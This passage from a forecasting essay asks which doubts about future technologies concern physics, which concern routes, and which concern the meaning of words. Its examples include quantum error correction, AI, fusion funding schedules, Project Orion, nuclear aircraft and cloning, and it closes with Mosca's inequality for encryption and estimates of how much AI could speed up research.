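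The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the late 1990s, answers this objection. Engineers can spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check for errors without disturbing the information. In a simple scheme, two errors have to happen close together to do any damage, so one layer of protection turns an error rate *p* into about *Ap*², where *A* depends on the scheme. With *k* layers the rate is

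(*Ap*)^(2^*k*) / *A*.

If *A* is 100, the threshold is 1%. If the initial error rate is 0.1%, one layer of error correction reduces it to one error in ten thousand operations, two layers to one in a million, and three to one in ten billion. If the initial rate is 2%, each layer increases it. A calculation can therefore be as long as you like if the initial error rate is below the threshold and you have enough qubits.

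The mathematician Gil Kalai accepts the threshold theorem for quantum error correction but doubts that any real device can meet its conditions. The theorem assumes that errors are rare and mostly independent, whereas Kalai expects errors in entangled qubits to be correlated and to strike many at once. He also argues that small noisy devices have too little computing power to produce the high-quality qubits that error correction needs. If he is right, better engineering can't push noise below the required level. Unlike a prediction that large quantum computers will come one day, this claim about what is physically possible can be challenged by experiments fairly soon.

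In December 2024, researchers at Google published tests of a logical qubit in three sizes, the largest using 101 physical qubits. Each increase in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, down to 0.143% per round of error correction. The largest logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one. In November 2025, a team led from Harvard reported that errors also fell with size in a very different machine, which used up to 448 atoms held by lasers. Kalai's argument gives no reason to expect these results, and they make his view a good deal less likely.

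Google's result doesn't show what happens at much larger sizes. If the improvement continued at the same rate, Google would need about 1,500 physical qubits to make one logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million rounds, and a useful computer needs many logical qubits. Google's researchers also tested a simpler code that corrects only one type of error, and found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour. Kalai worries about this kind of error, though engineers may well be able to remove the causes.

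### Machine intelligence

The dispute about artificial intelligence mixes questions about physics and mathematics with questions about what "intelligence" means. Fisher and Severini identify three non-technical disagreements, the first being whether non-biological intelligence is possible, and argue that none of them can be settled by scientific proof. In their view, intelligence is partly an abstract concept that depends on the beliefs of the person judging it. They add, following Bostrom, that even if only biology can produce intelligence, people might still reach superintelligence by improving biological brains.

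Whether their claim about proof is right depends on how intelligence is defined. Nobody can test for "genuine intelligence" until people agree on what would count, but a list of tasks is easy to test. By December 2026, AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked every step of some of the proofs. AI systems also often completed software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that made them. These results refute the claims that a machine could never do original mathematics and that only brains could solve such problems.

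A more careful claim of impossibility may still hold. Fisher and Severini quote Acemoglu's argument that an AI that learns from what people do won't outperform them. He applied this to tasks without good information about the desired outcome, such as much of management. AI can practise writing proofs and programs without copying anyone, because proofs can be checked and programs can be tested. Success in mathematics is therefore little evidence for or against his claim about management.

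In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue mathematically that nobody will create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and may use any learning method. The engineer has to produce a program of reasonable size that behaves as a person might in each situation, at least slightly more often than chance. They prove that a method that could always do this in a practical amount of time could also solve problems that most computer scientists believe no practical method can solve.

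Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof allows human behaviour to follow any pattern, including patterns designed to be as hard to learn as possible, but real behaviour has a particular structure. Learning systems also have built-in tendencies that suit some patterns better than others. A repaired proof would need to account for these and define "human-like" precisely.

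Other problems show the same gap between the hardest cases and real ones. Nobody has a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a list of places, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points. Language models also predict what people will write far better than chance, which suggests that human language, at least, is not among the patterns that are too hard to learn. Success in tested situations doesn't establish success across all human behaviour, as Van Rooij and colleagues could reply, but an AI doesn't have to behave like a person in every situation to do a person's work.

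In 1980 Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for choosing which symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the conversation. In Searle's view, a computer running a program is in the same position. He assumed that its performance was perfect, so better performance can't refute him. He did not deny that an artificial machine could think if it had whatever it is about a brain that produces understanding.

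AI's achievements by 2026 have therefore done little to settle whether AI can be conscious, and Caviola and Saad's respondents still gave an average 14% chance that digital minds are impossible. Nadella's claim that AI will never have "real empathy" is hard to test for a similar reason, since a sceptic can still say a chatbot's empathy isn't real even if it comforts people better than most humans can.

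### Physics, route or words

Here is what each doubt was about and how it stands:

| Doubt | Kind of dispute | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: no practical flying machine from known materials and forces | Route and usefulness | Wrong on both; he expected flight by other means |
| Rutherford: no useful energy from firing protons at atoms | Route | Right, but fission supplied the energy |
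| Smalley, 2001: no mechanical control of single reactions | Physics | Refuted for a few reactions |
| Smalley, 2003: very few reactions will work | Route | Open |
| Bussard's critics: no ramjet that runs on ordinary hydrogen | Route | Probably right; other starships unaffected |
| Kalai: noise will defeat large quantum computers | Physics | Less likely than it was, but open |
| Van Rooij and colleagues: no human-like AI from learning | Route | Proof disputed; much human work already within reach |
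| Searle: no understanding from a program alone | Meaning of words, and the nature of mind | Untouched by performance |

Most of these doubts were about a particular route to a capability, and a forecaster can often avoid them by predicting the capability without saying how people will achieve it. The predictions that people would fly and would use atomic energy held up despite Newcomb's and Rutherford's arguments. But a forecaster who leaves out the method can no longer cite a design as evidence. Someone who predicts interstellar travel without specifying the means doesn't have to answer Heppenheimer's calculation, but can't use Bussard's as support either.

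An ambiguous term can make people appear to agree when they don't. Two people may both accept that "human-level AI" will come, though one means a system that does all human work and the other means a conscious mind. A writer who treats its arrival as common ground and then draws a conclusion about machine rights has assumed that both expect a conscious mind, when the first person accepted only a claim about work.

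People remember sceptics who were wrong more than those who were right, so these cases don't show that sceptics are usually wrong. Newcomb is remembered because aeroplanes exist, but few people remember the many scientists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. Freitas and Merkle make the argument from past wonders that Newcomb criticised when they compare people who doubt assemblers with those who said that flight to the Moon was impossible.

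Beliefs about whether a technology is possible can also affect whether it gets built. Freitas and Merkle complain that scepticism held back research on assemblers, and Drexler told Smalley much the same. Conversely, Fisher and Severini write that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

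## Technologies that were possible and did not arrive

Some technologies have failed to arrive even though hardly anyone doubted the physics. Stars run on fusion, and people have released fusion energy in bombs since 1952, but no fusion power station has ever supplied a grid. Engineers ran a jet engine on a nuclear reactor in 1956, but no nuclear-powered bomber followed. Such cases test premise 3, that people will eventually develop whatever is feasible if research continues. They also show how much development depends on continued funding.

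### Five schedules for fusion

A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must be at about 100 million degrees and stay dense enough for long enough. In the 1970s the favoured machine was the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds the hot gas in a magnetic field.

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) contains five schedules, or "Logics", for reaching a demonstration power station. The planners wrote that need, intent and funding were "finally decided by others", so they described what each level of support would probably deliver.

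| Schedule | Support | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level, to develop basic understanding | Might never come | – |
| Logic II | Moderate growth; new projects wait for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but limited; many problems tackled at once | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money only a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
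| Logic V | All reasonable requests met immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower plan, Logic II, had lower annual budgets than Logic III but a higher total cost. Nearly two-thirds of the cost of Logic III was for operations and equipment, which the programme would have to pay for every year until the reactor ran, and under Logic II that would take longer. If a budget covers only the running of existing laboratories, no money is left for the next machine and the reactor is never finished.

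The dates depended on results as well as effort. Under Logic III, a demonstration tokamak might run in 1995 if the physics and engineering went well, or in 2005 if they went badly. If the physics results were poor, the planners gave no date, only a reassessment in 1982.

### What Congress paid for

In October 1980 President Carter signed an act that called for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort to build a demonstration fusion plant. Dean (2004) describes the aftermath in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. The energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried out the act. In 1990 a high-level panel proposed a new target of 2025 and nearly doubling the budget in six years. Congress cut the budget by a third in 1996, then ordered the closure of the country's largest tokamak and withdrawal from ITER, an international project to build a much bigger one. Dean is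 not a neutral source, since he had chaired the planning in 1976, but the budgets support his account.

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists the money that Congress approved for magnetic fusion each year. The amounts for 1978 to 1998 total about $4.5 billion at 1978 prices, which is 29% of the cost of Logic III and 41% of what Logic II required by 1998. Spending was slightly above the Logic II schedule in the first two years and then fell below it. In 1988 it was about $190 million at 1978 prices, compared with $572 million under Logic II and $879 million under Logic III. The 1976 plan therefore gives no date for the programme that Congress funded.

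A shrinking budget can turn a delay into a permanent absence without anyone deciding to give up. Between 1978 and 1998 the budget fell by an average of 5.8% a year after inflation. If that decline had continued for ever, total spending from 1978 onwards would have approached

$325 million / 0.058 ≈ $5.6 billion,

or about a third of the cost of Logic III. A budget that stayed at the 1978 level would have passed $15.5 billion after 48 years, although a programme that slow would have cost more in the end. The physics is the same in both cases. With steady funding the question is when the reactor will come, and with funding that fades away it is whether it will come at all.

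Officials stopped giving dates as funding fell. Rowberg writes that by January 2000 the Department of Energy had no target for commercial fusion power. In 1999, a government task force had concluded that the main scientific question, whether a fusion reaction with a commercially attractive energy gain could be sustained, "can and will be solved". Dean reports that the task force said the timing would depend on creativity, management, funding and international cooperation, among other things. Well-informed people thus made a prediction without a date, but it covered only the science. Rowberg expected the remaining engineering to be about as hard as the science, so the task force could be right even if nobody ever builds a fusion power station.

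Support for fusion didn't follow progress in the laboratory either. Conn (1999) argues in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that outside events caused all the programme's major gains in support and its downturns, and that scientific achievements alone had never produced a large, sustained rise. A forecaster in 1976 with a perfect understanding of plasma would still have had to predict oil prices to know how support would change.

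But lack of money is only part of the explanation. The United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and by 2000 Europe and Japan had considerably larger programmes than it did, but they had no fusion power station either. The United States did build its biggest tokamak, yet the experiments meant to demonstrate scientific feasibility were repeatedly delayed. By 2000 the best tokamaks had produced about 0.6 times as much fusion power as it took to heat the fuel, a ratio known as *Q*. Rowberg says that a working reactor needs a *Q* above 10. Logic III might well have missed its 1998 date even with full funding, but the forecast can't be scored because it depended on funding that never came.

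### Fusion in 2026

ITER better shows what happens when governments do pay. Thirty-five nations are building it in France. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), construction began in 2010 with the first plasma due in 2018, which officials later moved to 2025. The current plan calls for deuterium-only fusion in 2035. Europe's five sections of the reactor vessel took 16 years to make. Assembly has recently gone better, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine modules almost six months early.

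ITER's target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of 10, but it will generate no electricity. Turbines that converted 40% of the fusion power to electricity would supply 200 megawatts. Running the machine may take about 300 megawatts of electricity on top of the heating, so even at a *Q* of 10, ITER would use more electricity than it produced.

Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, has achieved a *Q* above 1. When it first did so in 2022, the pellet released 3.15 megajoules after absorbing 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will start its SPARC tokamak within months and has designed it for a *Q* above 10. Shankland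 works for the company, but the company has already tested the magnets that outside physicists doubted it could build.

Private investors are now providing part of the funding that fusion lacked for decades. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) reports $3.8 billion of private investment in the first eight months of 2026. At a yearly rate, this is more than $1 billion in 1978 prices, well above the average of about $740 million a year in Logic III. The comparison favors the companies because they haven't spent all the money yet and have divided it among many competing designs.

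Predicted dates for fusion power have returned as investment has grown. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that some 70% of fusion firms expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, says that connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" in the next five to ten years, a prediction that can be checked by 2036.

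Even if a fusion reactor works, nobody may buy it. McCrone (2026), in *The Big Questions Facing Nuclear Fusion Energy*, thinks fusion might produce energy reliably within 10 to 20 years but asks whether it will ever compete with solar and wind power. Gullström (2026), in *Fusionsboom*, reports the same doubt from a study in *Nature Energy*, and quotes John Holdren, who chaired a presidential panel that asked for more fusion funding in 1997, as saying that the hype has gone much too far. MIT News' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* describes an "economic *Q*", devised by Dennis Whyte and others, which must exceed one before a plant brings a net economic gain. That number depends on how cheap the alternatives become as well as on physics.

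Fusion now seems more likely to arrive late than never. Somebody will probably demonstrate a net gain in electricity if the present effort continues. Whether fusion will ever supply a large share of the world's power is much less certain.

### A spaceship driven by bombs

Project Orion, which began in 1958 at the American company General Atomic, was a design for a spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions. The ship would eject small bombs behind it, and each blast would push against a heavy plate mounted on huge shock absorbers. The designers expected early versions to have an effective exhaust speed of about 20 km/s. At that exhaust speed, by the rocket equation, a ship that needs to change its speed by 20 km/s would weigh 2.7 times as much at the start as at the end. For a rocket that burns hydrogen, the ratio would be 94.

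The project went only a little beyond calculations. In November 1959 a model one metre across rose tens of metres on a series of chemical explosions. Graphite-coated steel spheres had survived close to a nuclear test in the Pacific and lost only a thin surface layer, which suggested that a plate could withstand the blasts. Nobody flew even a model on nuclear explosions, so nobody knows whether the plate and shock absorbers would have survived hundreds of them in a row.

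Several things stopped the work. A launch from the ground would have spread fallout, and a 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space made any flight illegal. The Air Force had no convincing military use for the ship, and NASA, which had committed to chemical rockets for the Moon landings, wouldn't share the cost. Funding ended in 1965 after roughly $10 million. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on the design, complained that year that politics had suppressed a major expansion of human technology. Hard engineering problems remained, but no one had shown that they were insoluble.

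### Reactors in aircraft

The nuclear-powered aircraft programme received a hundred times as much funding. From 1946 the US military wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Its engines would use a reactor, instead of burning fuel, to heat the air that drives the turbine. In 1956 engineers in Idaho ran a modified jet engine on a reactor's heat. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a reactor on board to study radiation and shielding, though its ordinary engines provided all the thrust.

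Engineers on the American nuclear-powered aircraft programme never found a good way to protect the crew from radiation. A reactor needs many tonnes of shielding, and every tonne makes the aircraft slower or reduces the weight of weapons it can carry. A crash could also contaminate the surrounding area. When President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion, he said that the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was still very remote.

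By then the military had other ways to do the job planned for a nuclear-powered bomber. In 1949 a conventional bomber had flown around the world without landing by refueling in the air. Ballistic missiles could reach distant targets in half an hour. Nuclear submarines could hide for months, and the weight of reactor shielding matters much less in a ship than in an aircraft. The nuclear-powered bomber might have flown eventually, but the military had little reason left to build it.

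### Affordable to nobody, or forbidden

In an essay for Locus (2009), the science fiction scholar Gary Westfahl examines why so many predictions about technology fail. One of his examples is the city of the future, with a domed centre and moving pavements. He writes that engineers could build it now but no city could afford it, and that New York voters would be unlikely to elect a mayor who proposed a 50% sales tax to pay for the pavements. He calls the mistake of overlooking such expense the "Fallacy of Universal Wealth". A related mistake, the "Fallacy of Inevitable Technology", is to assume that people will adopt a new device just because it works.

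Cost alone is a weak reason to predict that a technology will never arrive. If incomes grew by 2% a year for a century while the price of the pavements stayed the same, a tax of about 7% would raise as much as 50% does now. In practice the price would probably rise too, because construction takes a lot of labour and wages rise with incomes. But even a very rich city may prefer to spend its money on something else, and more time won't get the product built if nobody wants it.

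Human cloning, another of Westfahl's examples, is a case of deliberate restraint. Researchers in Scotland produced Dolly, a clone made from an adult sheep's cell, in 1996. A team in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Many countries forbid cloning people, and Westfahl thought moral objections would delay it and might prevent it for ever.

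Part of the objection is about safety. The Chinese team transferred 79 embryos into surrogate mothers to get its two healthy monkeys, and few people would accept such losses in humans. Better techniques could weaken this objection, but researchers can't easily show that human cloning is safe without trying it. Some people would object even to a perfectly safe method because they think it wrong to choose a child's entire genetic make-up. The restraint has lasted about thirty years, which shows that people can leave a technology unused when much of the knowledge is available, but this is far too short a time to show that they always will.

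### A device or a capability

A defender of Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture can reply that these technologies could still arrive, because the conjecture sets no deadline. Nobody has worked on fusion reactors or nuclear-powered flight for as long as a century. Treaties can change, and the calculations for Orion will be as valid in 2300 as they were in 1965. Nuclear-powered flight may already have returned as a missile: in October 2025 Russia announced that a cruise missile with a nuclear engine had flown 14,000 km. Because a missile has no crew, it avoids the old programme's worst problem, which was shielding the crew.

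This reply is fair, and the missile shows that a cancelled project may later be revived. But because of censoring (we can observe outcomes only up to the present), the same reply applies equally to every technology that hasn't arrived, including any that never will.

The defender can add that the conjecture is about "important basic capabilities" and not about particular devices. Bostrom himself leaves room for an indirect route. How well this defence works depends on the case:

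- **Nuclear aircraft:** If the capability is to threaten any target on Earth at short notice, missiles and submarines supplied it. If it is to keep a large crewed aircraft in the air for weeks without refuelling, nothing has.
- **Orion:** Chemical rockets have sent robotic probes to Saturn, where Orion's designers hoped to go themselves. No other device can yet take a large crew there and back.
- **Fusion:** Fission, solar and wind power already produce electricity without burning fossil fuels. They don't supply the fusion rockets that Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes would use to slow down from 80% of the speed of light.
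- **The domed city:** Air conditioning keeps people comfortable one building at a time. Moving pavements exist in airports, so people have that capability and have simply declined to use it in the streets.
- **Cloning:** Researchers can now turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells, which removes one reason to make cloned embryos. No substitute can produce a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person.

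The defence therefore succeeds when the capability serves a purpose that people had all along, such as deterring an enemy or keeping cool. It is weaker when the device would do something entirely new. A forecaster can nearly always define the purpose so broadly that something already serves it, but the forecast then gives little information. Solar panels may well prove right someone who predicted in 1976 that people would one day have plentiful electricity without coal or oil, but that would not be evidence that fusion power is coming.

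Evidence for a broad prediction may count against a narrower one. A substitute that fulfils the broad prediction also removes a reason to build the original device, as refuelling tankers and missiles did for the nuclear-powered bomber. Rowberg warned in 2000 that advances in solar power or fission could make fusion unnecessary. Such advances would make clean power more likely but could make fusion less likely, so evidence that people will get clean power somehow shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in fusion.

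A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by describing the performance in advance and leaving the method open. "People will travel to Saturn and back within three years" allows for bombs, fusion engines or something nobody has thought of, but a robotic probe wouldn't fulfil it. The forecaster also needs to define "important" in advance. If cloned people never appear, a defender could say that cloning wasn't important after all. That may be true, but it protects the conjecture only if the defender was willing to say so beforehand.

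## Which conclusions survive without a date

A forecaster who has defined a capability carefully, and shown that people will probably achieve it, still has to draw a conclusion from the forecast. Premise 6 of the argument for bracketing timelines is that this conclusion depends on whether X arrives and not on when. But "when" can mean several things:

- the calendar date, such as 2050 or 2400
- the order of inventions, such as whether a vaccine arrives before the engineered disease it prevents
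- the speed of the transition from the first crude version to widespread use
- the time people have to prepare, compared with the time they need

A writer can leave out the calendar date and still rely on another assumption about timing. For example, a writer can predict that a new weapon will upset the balance of power without naming a year, but the prediction holds only if one country gets well ahead before its rivals catch up.

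### Soon and suddenly

In his critique of Drexler on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson agrees that physics allows factories that place atoms precisely, and thinks Drexler is probably right about seven of their eventual effects. Such factories would reduce the relative demand for rare elements, waste less material, shorten supply chains, need less capital, and switch quickly from one product to another. They would not be much bigger than their products, and would make them for little more than the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials. Hanson calls these conclusions useful for working out how such factories would affect society. The conclusions would hold whether the factories arrived in 2060 or 2600.

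The same physics is consistent with very different histories. Technology could keep growing at its current rate for a few centuries until it reached the limits Drexler describes. Or growth could fall to a tenth of that rate and continue for millennia, while income per person sank to subsistence level. Writing 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, Hanson guessed that people had come 10–30% of the way with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years. It is also hard to know what 10% of the way means before anyone has reached the end.

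Drexler writes as if the technology will arrive suddenly and perhaps soon, in a change "unfolding at Internet speeds". Hanson finds no argument for this except that the finished factories could do many things quickly. He replies that jets can circle the world quickly, but that hardly meant the first country with any industry could take over the world.

Several of Drexler's social conclusions depend on a sudden arrival. He fears a dangerous military imbalance, because competitors usually reach a new technology years apart. How much a two-year lead matters depends on the rate of growth. If military production doubles every 20 years, the leader is 7% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader would be ahead by a factor of nearly 17 million if energy and materials didn't run out first. These figures are the same whether the race happens in 2040 or 2340, so Drexler's argument requires a claim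 about speed but not a date. His worry that terrorists will get hold of the factories is also much more serious if governments have months rather than decades to control access.

Drexler's case about the last stage is stronger than Hanson allows. If a factory can copy itself in a week, its owner could have about a million factories after 20 weeks, even if the first one took centuries to develop. But the factories developed just before it would probably be nearly as good, and rivals might own those.

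Drexler also expects so much wealth that nations will have little reason to fight over resources. Sudden growth would make people much richer until the population caught up, but very slow growth might not make them richer at all. Hanson's other objection doesn't depend on timing. Most economists no longer believe that people will stop wanting more once they have "enough", so people with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still struggle to get ahead.

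### Which comes first

After stating his Technological Completion Conjecture, Bostrom asks what would follow if people eventually obtained every important basic capability. He writes that the answer "may depend on the order in which technologies are developed", as well as on laws, culture, individual choices and chance. For example, a civilisation that gets a terrible weapon before the defence against it may not survive to obtain the remaining capabilities.

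Forecasters can sometimes predict the order in which technologies will arrive without predicting any dates. Suppose a defence and a weapon arrive independently, with constant yearly chances *d* and *w*. If they can't arrive in the same year, the chance that the defence comes first is *d*/(*d* + *w*). With mean waits of 50 years for the defence and 100 for the weapon, this chance is two-thirds. If all research slows to a tenth of the speed, the waits become 500 and 1,000 years, but the chance is still two-thirds. Doubling the rate of progress on the defence alone raises it to 80% at either speed. People who disagree about the general pace of technology can therefore agree about which research to speed up.

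This works only if neither invention depends on the other. Researchers may need a sample of the weapon to test a defence, in which case the weapon has to come first. The important factor is then how long they have between building the weapon in a laboratory and somebody using it.

### From "if" to "now"

Some writers use an undated possibility to demand action today. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to this in the ethics of nanotechnology. He describes "if-and-then" statements, which begin with a possibility and end with a consequence that people must deal with immediately. One of his examples is the claim that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. The conclusion assumes the technology is on its way, although the premise is only hypothetical.

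Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional" and gives an extreme example about ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he thinks some advocates turn this into the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder, even if the research has only a remote chance of success. He also complains that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of nature allow with what people can build, which is the gap between premises 1 and 2.

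Nordmann worries that because ethical concern is limited, people who debate machines that read thoughts may neglect deep-brain stimulation, which already affects patients' movements and moods as soon as it is switched on. He contrasts such debates with the response to global warming, in which the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it.

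Nordmann criticizes a 2006 essay in which Bostrom argued that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. That seems unfair, because Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved attention, and he gave a date by which to judge it. As of December 2026, with AI doing a growing share of AI research, Bostrom's advice looks much better than Nordmann's view that the scenario "remains incredible". Nordmann's doubts about molecular manufacturing have held up better, since experimenters are still placing a few atoms at a time.

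The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is a distraction. She argued that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely event if the event would be bad enough. She thought ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, even if it isn't current or likely.

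Defenders of speculative ethics also argue that it is better to be prepared than sorry. Nordmann and Rip (2009) reply in *Mind the gap revisited* that people who prepare for one thing have less time for others. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Roache wants effort to go where it does the most good, and Nordmann thinks it does more good on present technologies.

Whether to prepare for X now or later depends on when X is likely to arrive. Suppose preparation takes ten years and somebody proposes waiting ten years to start. The delay does harm if X arrives between year 10 and year 20. The probability of that is 24% if X has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, and 1% if the yearly chance is 0.1%. In both cases X is certain to arrive eventually if research never ends, so knowing that it will arrive doesn't help us decide when to start.

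Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology as long as writers are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. Similarly, according to an Oxford Martin School opinion piece, abstract examples of idealised technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations. This is sensible advice about technologies whose features nobody knows, but it is too strict if preparation takes so long that people who wait for the details will start too late.

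### Mosca's inequality

Encryption is a case of this kind. A large quantum computer could break the methods that protect most digital communication, and spies can copy encrypted messages now and store them until they have one. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, considers whether people will be ready in time. His test uses three quantities:

- *x*, the number of years for which the information must stay secret
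- *y*, the number of years it will take to replace the encryption
- *z*, the number of years until somebody can break the present encryption

People should worry if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years their messages must stay secret, *y* is the number of years they will keep using the old encryption, and *z* is the number of years until the threat arrives. The last messages sent with the old encryption must stay secret until year *x* + *y*, so if the threat arrives before then, someone can read them while they still matter.

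The replacement time *y* is long because encryption is built into so many systems. According to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing*, a company can remove a corrupt insider or patch a software bug soon after discovering the problem, but it needs many years to replace the cryptography its other systems depend on.

Suppose the information must stay secret for 10 years and the replacement takes 7, so *x* + *y* is 17. If one forecaster expects the threat in 12 years, the last messages would be exposed for 5 years. If another expects it in 16 years, they would be exposed for 1 year. Both forecasters agree that the work should start now. A third, who expects the threat in 40 years, can wait 23 years before starting. The argument for starting now therefore doesn't need an exact date, but it does need the threat to come within 17 years.

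The range depends on what people want to protect. For a payment card that expires in three years, *x* + *y* is 10 years, and all three forecasters can wait. The sum rises to 57 years for the name of an informer that must stay secret for 50 years, and all three should start now. An argument for early action can cover a wide range of timelines if preparation is slow or its effects must last a long time.

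Most forecasters would give a spread of probabilities for *z* rather than a single number. Suppose starting now costs $1 million more than starting later, and exposure would cost $50 million. Starting now is then worthwhile on average if there is more than a 2% chance that the threat arrives in time to expose the messages. The experts in Mosca and Piani's 2025 survey gave much higher chances than that of the threat arriving within the next ten years alone.

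According to ISACA's *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, people once asked *if* quantum computers would become a reality and now ask *when*. People still asking the first question can also use Mosca's test. Someone who, like Kalai, is 90% sure that noise will defeat large quantum computers could still put the chance of one within 17 years at more than 2%.

### A route nobody was dating

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about a different threat to encryption (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used online. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics, they "have always existed". The companies said that the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to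 resist quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

Nobody needed a quantum computer to find these weaknesses, though forecasters had spent more than a decade estimating when somebody would build a large enough one. Mosca's test still applies, because he defined *z* to include any other relevant advance. *z* therefore depends on whichever advance comes first, while experts had mostly been trying to predict only the quantum computer. A forecaster who correctly expects quantum computers in 40 years could still be wrong to wait. If there is a 10% chance of a quantum attack within 17 years and an independent 20% chance of a mathematical one, the chance of at least one is 28%.

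If several technologies could cause the same harm, there is good reason to base a warning on the harm people fear, such as strangers reading their messages, rather than on the machine they expect to cause it. This also favours early preparation, because the first of these technologies will never arrive later than the one everybody is watching, and will often arrive sooner.

The time needed to prepare can change too. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own encryption in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems ready sooner. If an organisation can cut *y* from 7 years to 1, *x* + *y* falls from 17 years to 11. The forecaster who expects the threat in 12 years can then wait a year before starting. But replacing encryption faster does not protect messages that somebody has already copied.

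Replacements can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use. Organisations that make their encryption easy to replace would be better protected against such weaknesses than those that plan for a single switch, and they can do this without predicting which method will fail.

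### From automated research to starships

AI could also change how quickly other technologies arrive. One commenter on Hanson's post thought his estimate for nanotechnology made sense if people did the work, but that sophisticated machine intelligence could reasonably be expected to speed it up. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, goes much further and thinks a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Her forecast counts from the arrival of those AIs rather than from a calendar year, so people with very different timelines for AI could accept it.

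Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's forecast and divides the argument for it into two steps. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it has automated AI research, which Epoch finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build the machines in the forecast within a couple of years. Almost nobody has examined this second step, although a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, no matter who does the work.

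A calculation shows why the second step matters. Suppose nanotechnology needs a century of research at today's pace, and AI makes everything except physical experiments 100 times faster. If experiments account for 20 of those years, the research still takes about 21 years. To finish in two years, experiments could account for only about one year of the century. AIs might reduce that share by running more experiments at once or learning more from each, but predicting how long the research will take still requires an estimate of it.

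Epoch proposes using exploratory engineering to estimate how long a technology would take to develop. Researchers would define the technology and specify how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what machinery they control. Epoch knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

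Some people object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch answers that researchers can start by considering what a billion AIs could do if each matched the best human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This is a lower bound, like Drexler's, so smarter AIs might still succeed where the expert-level ones would fail. In that case, people debating the question would at least know what the smarter AIs had to do better.

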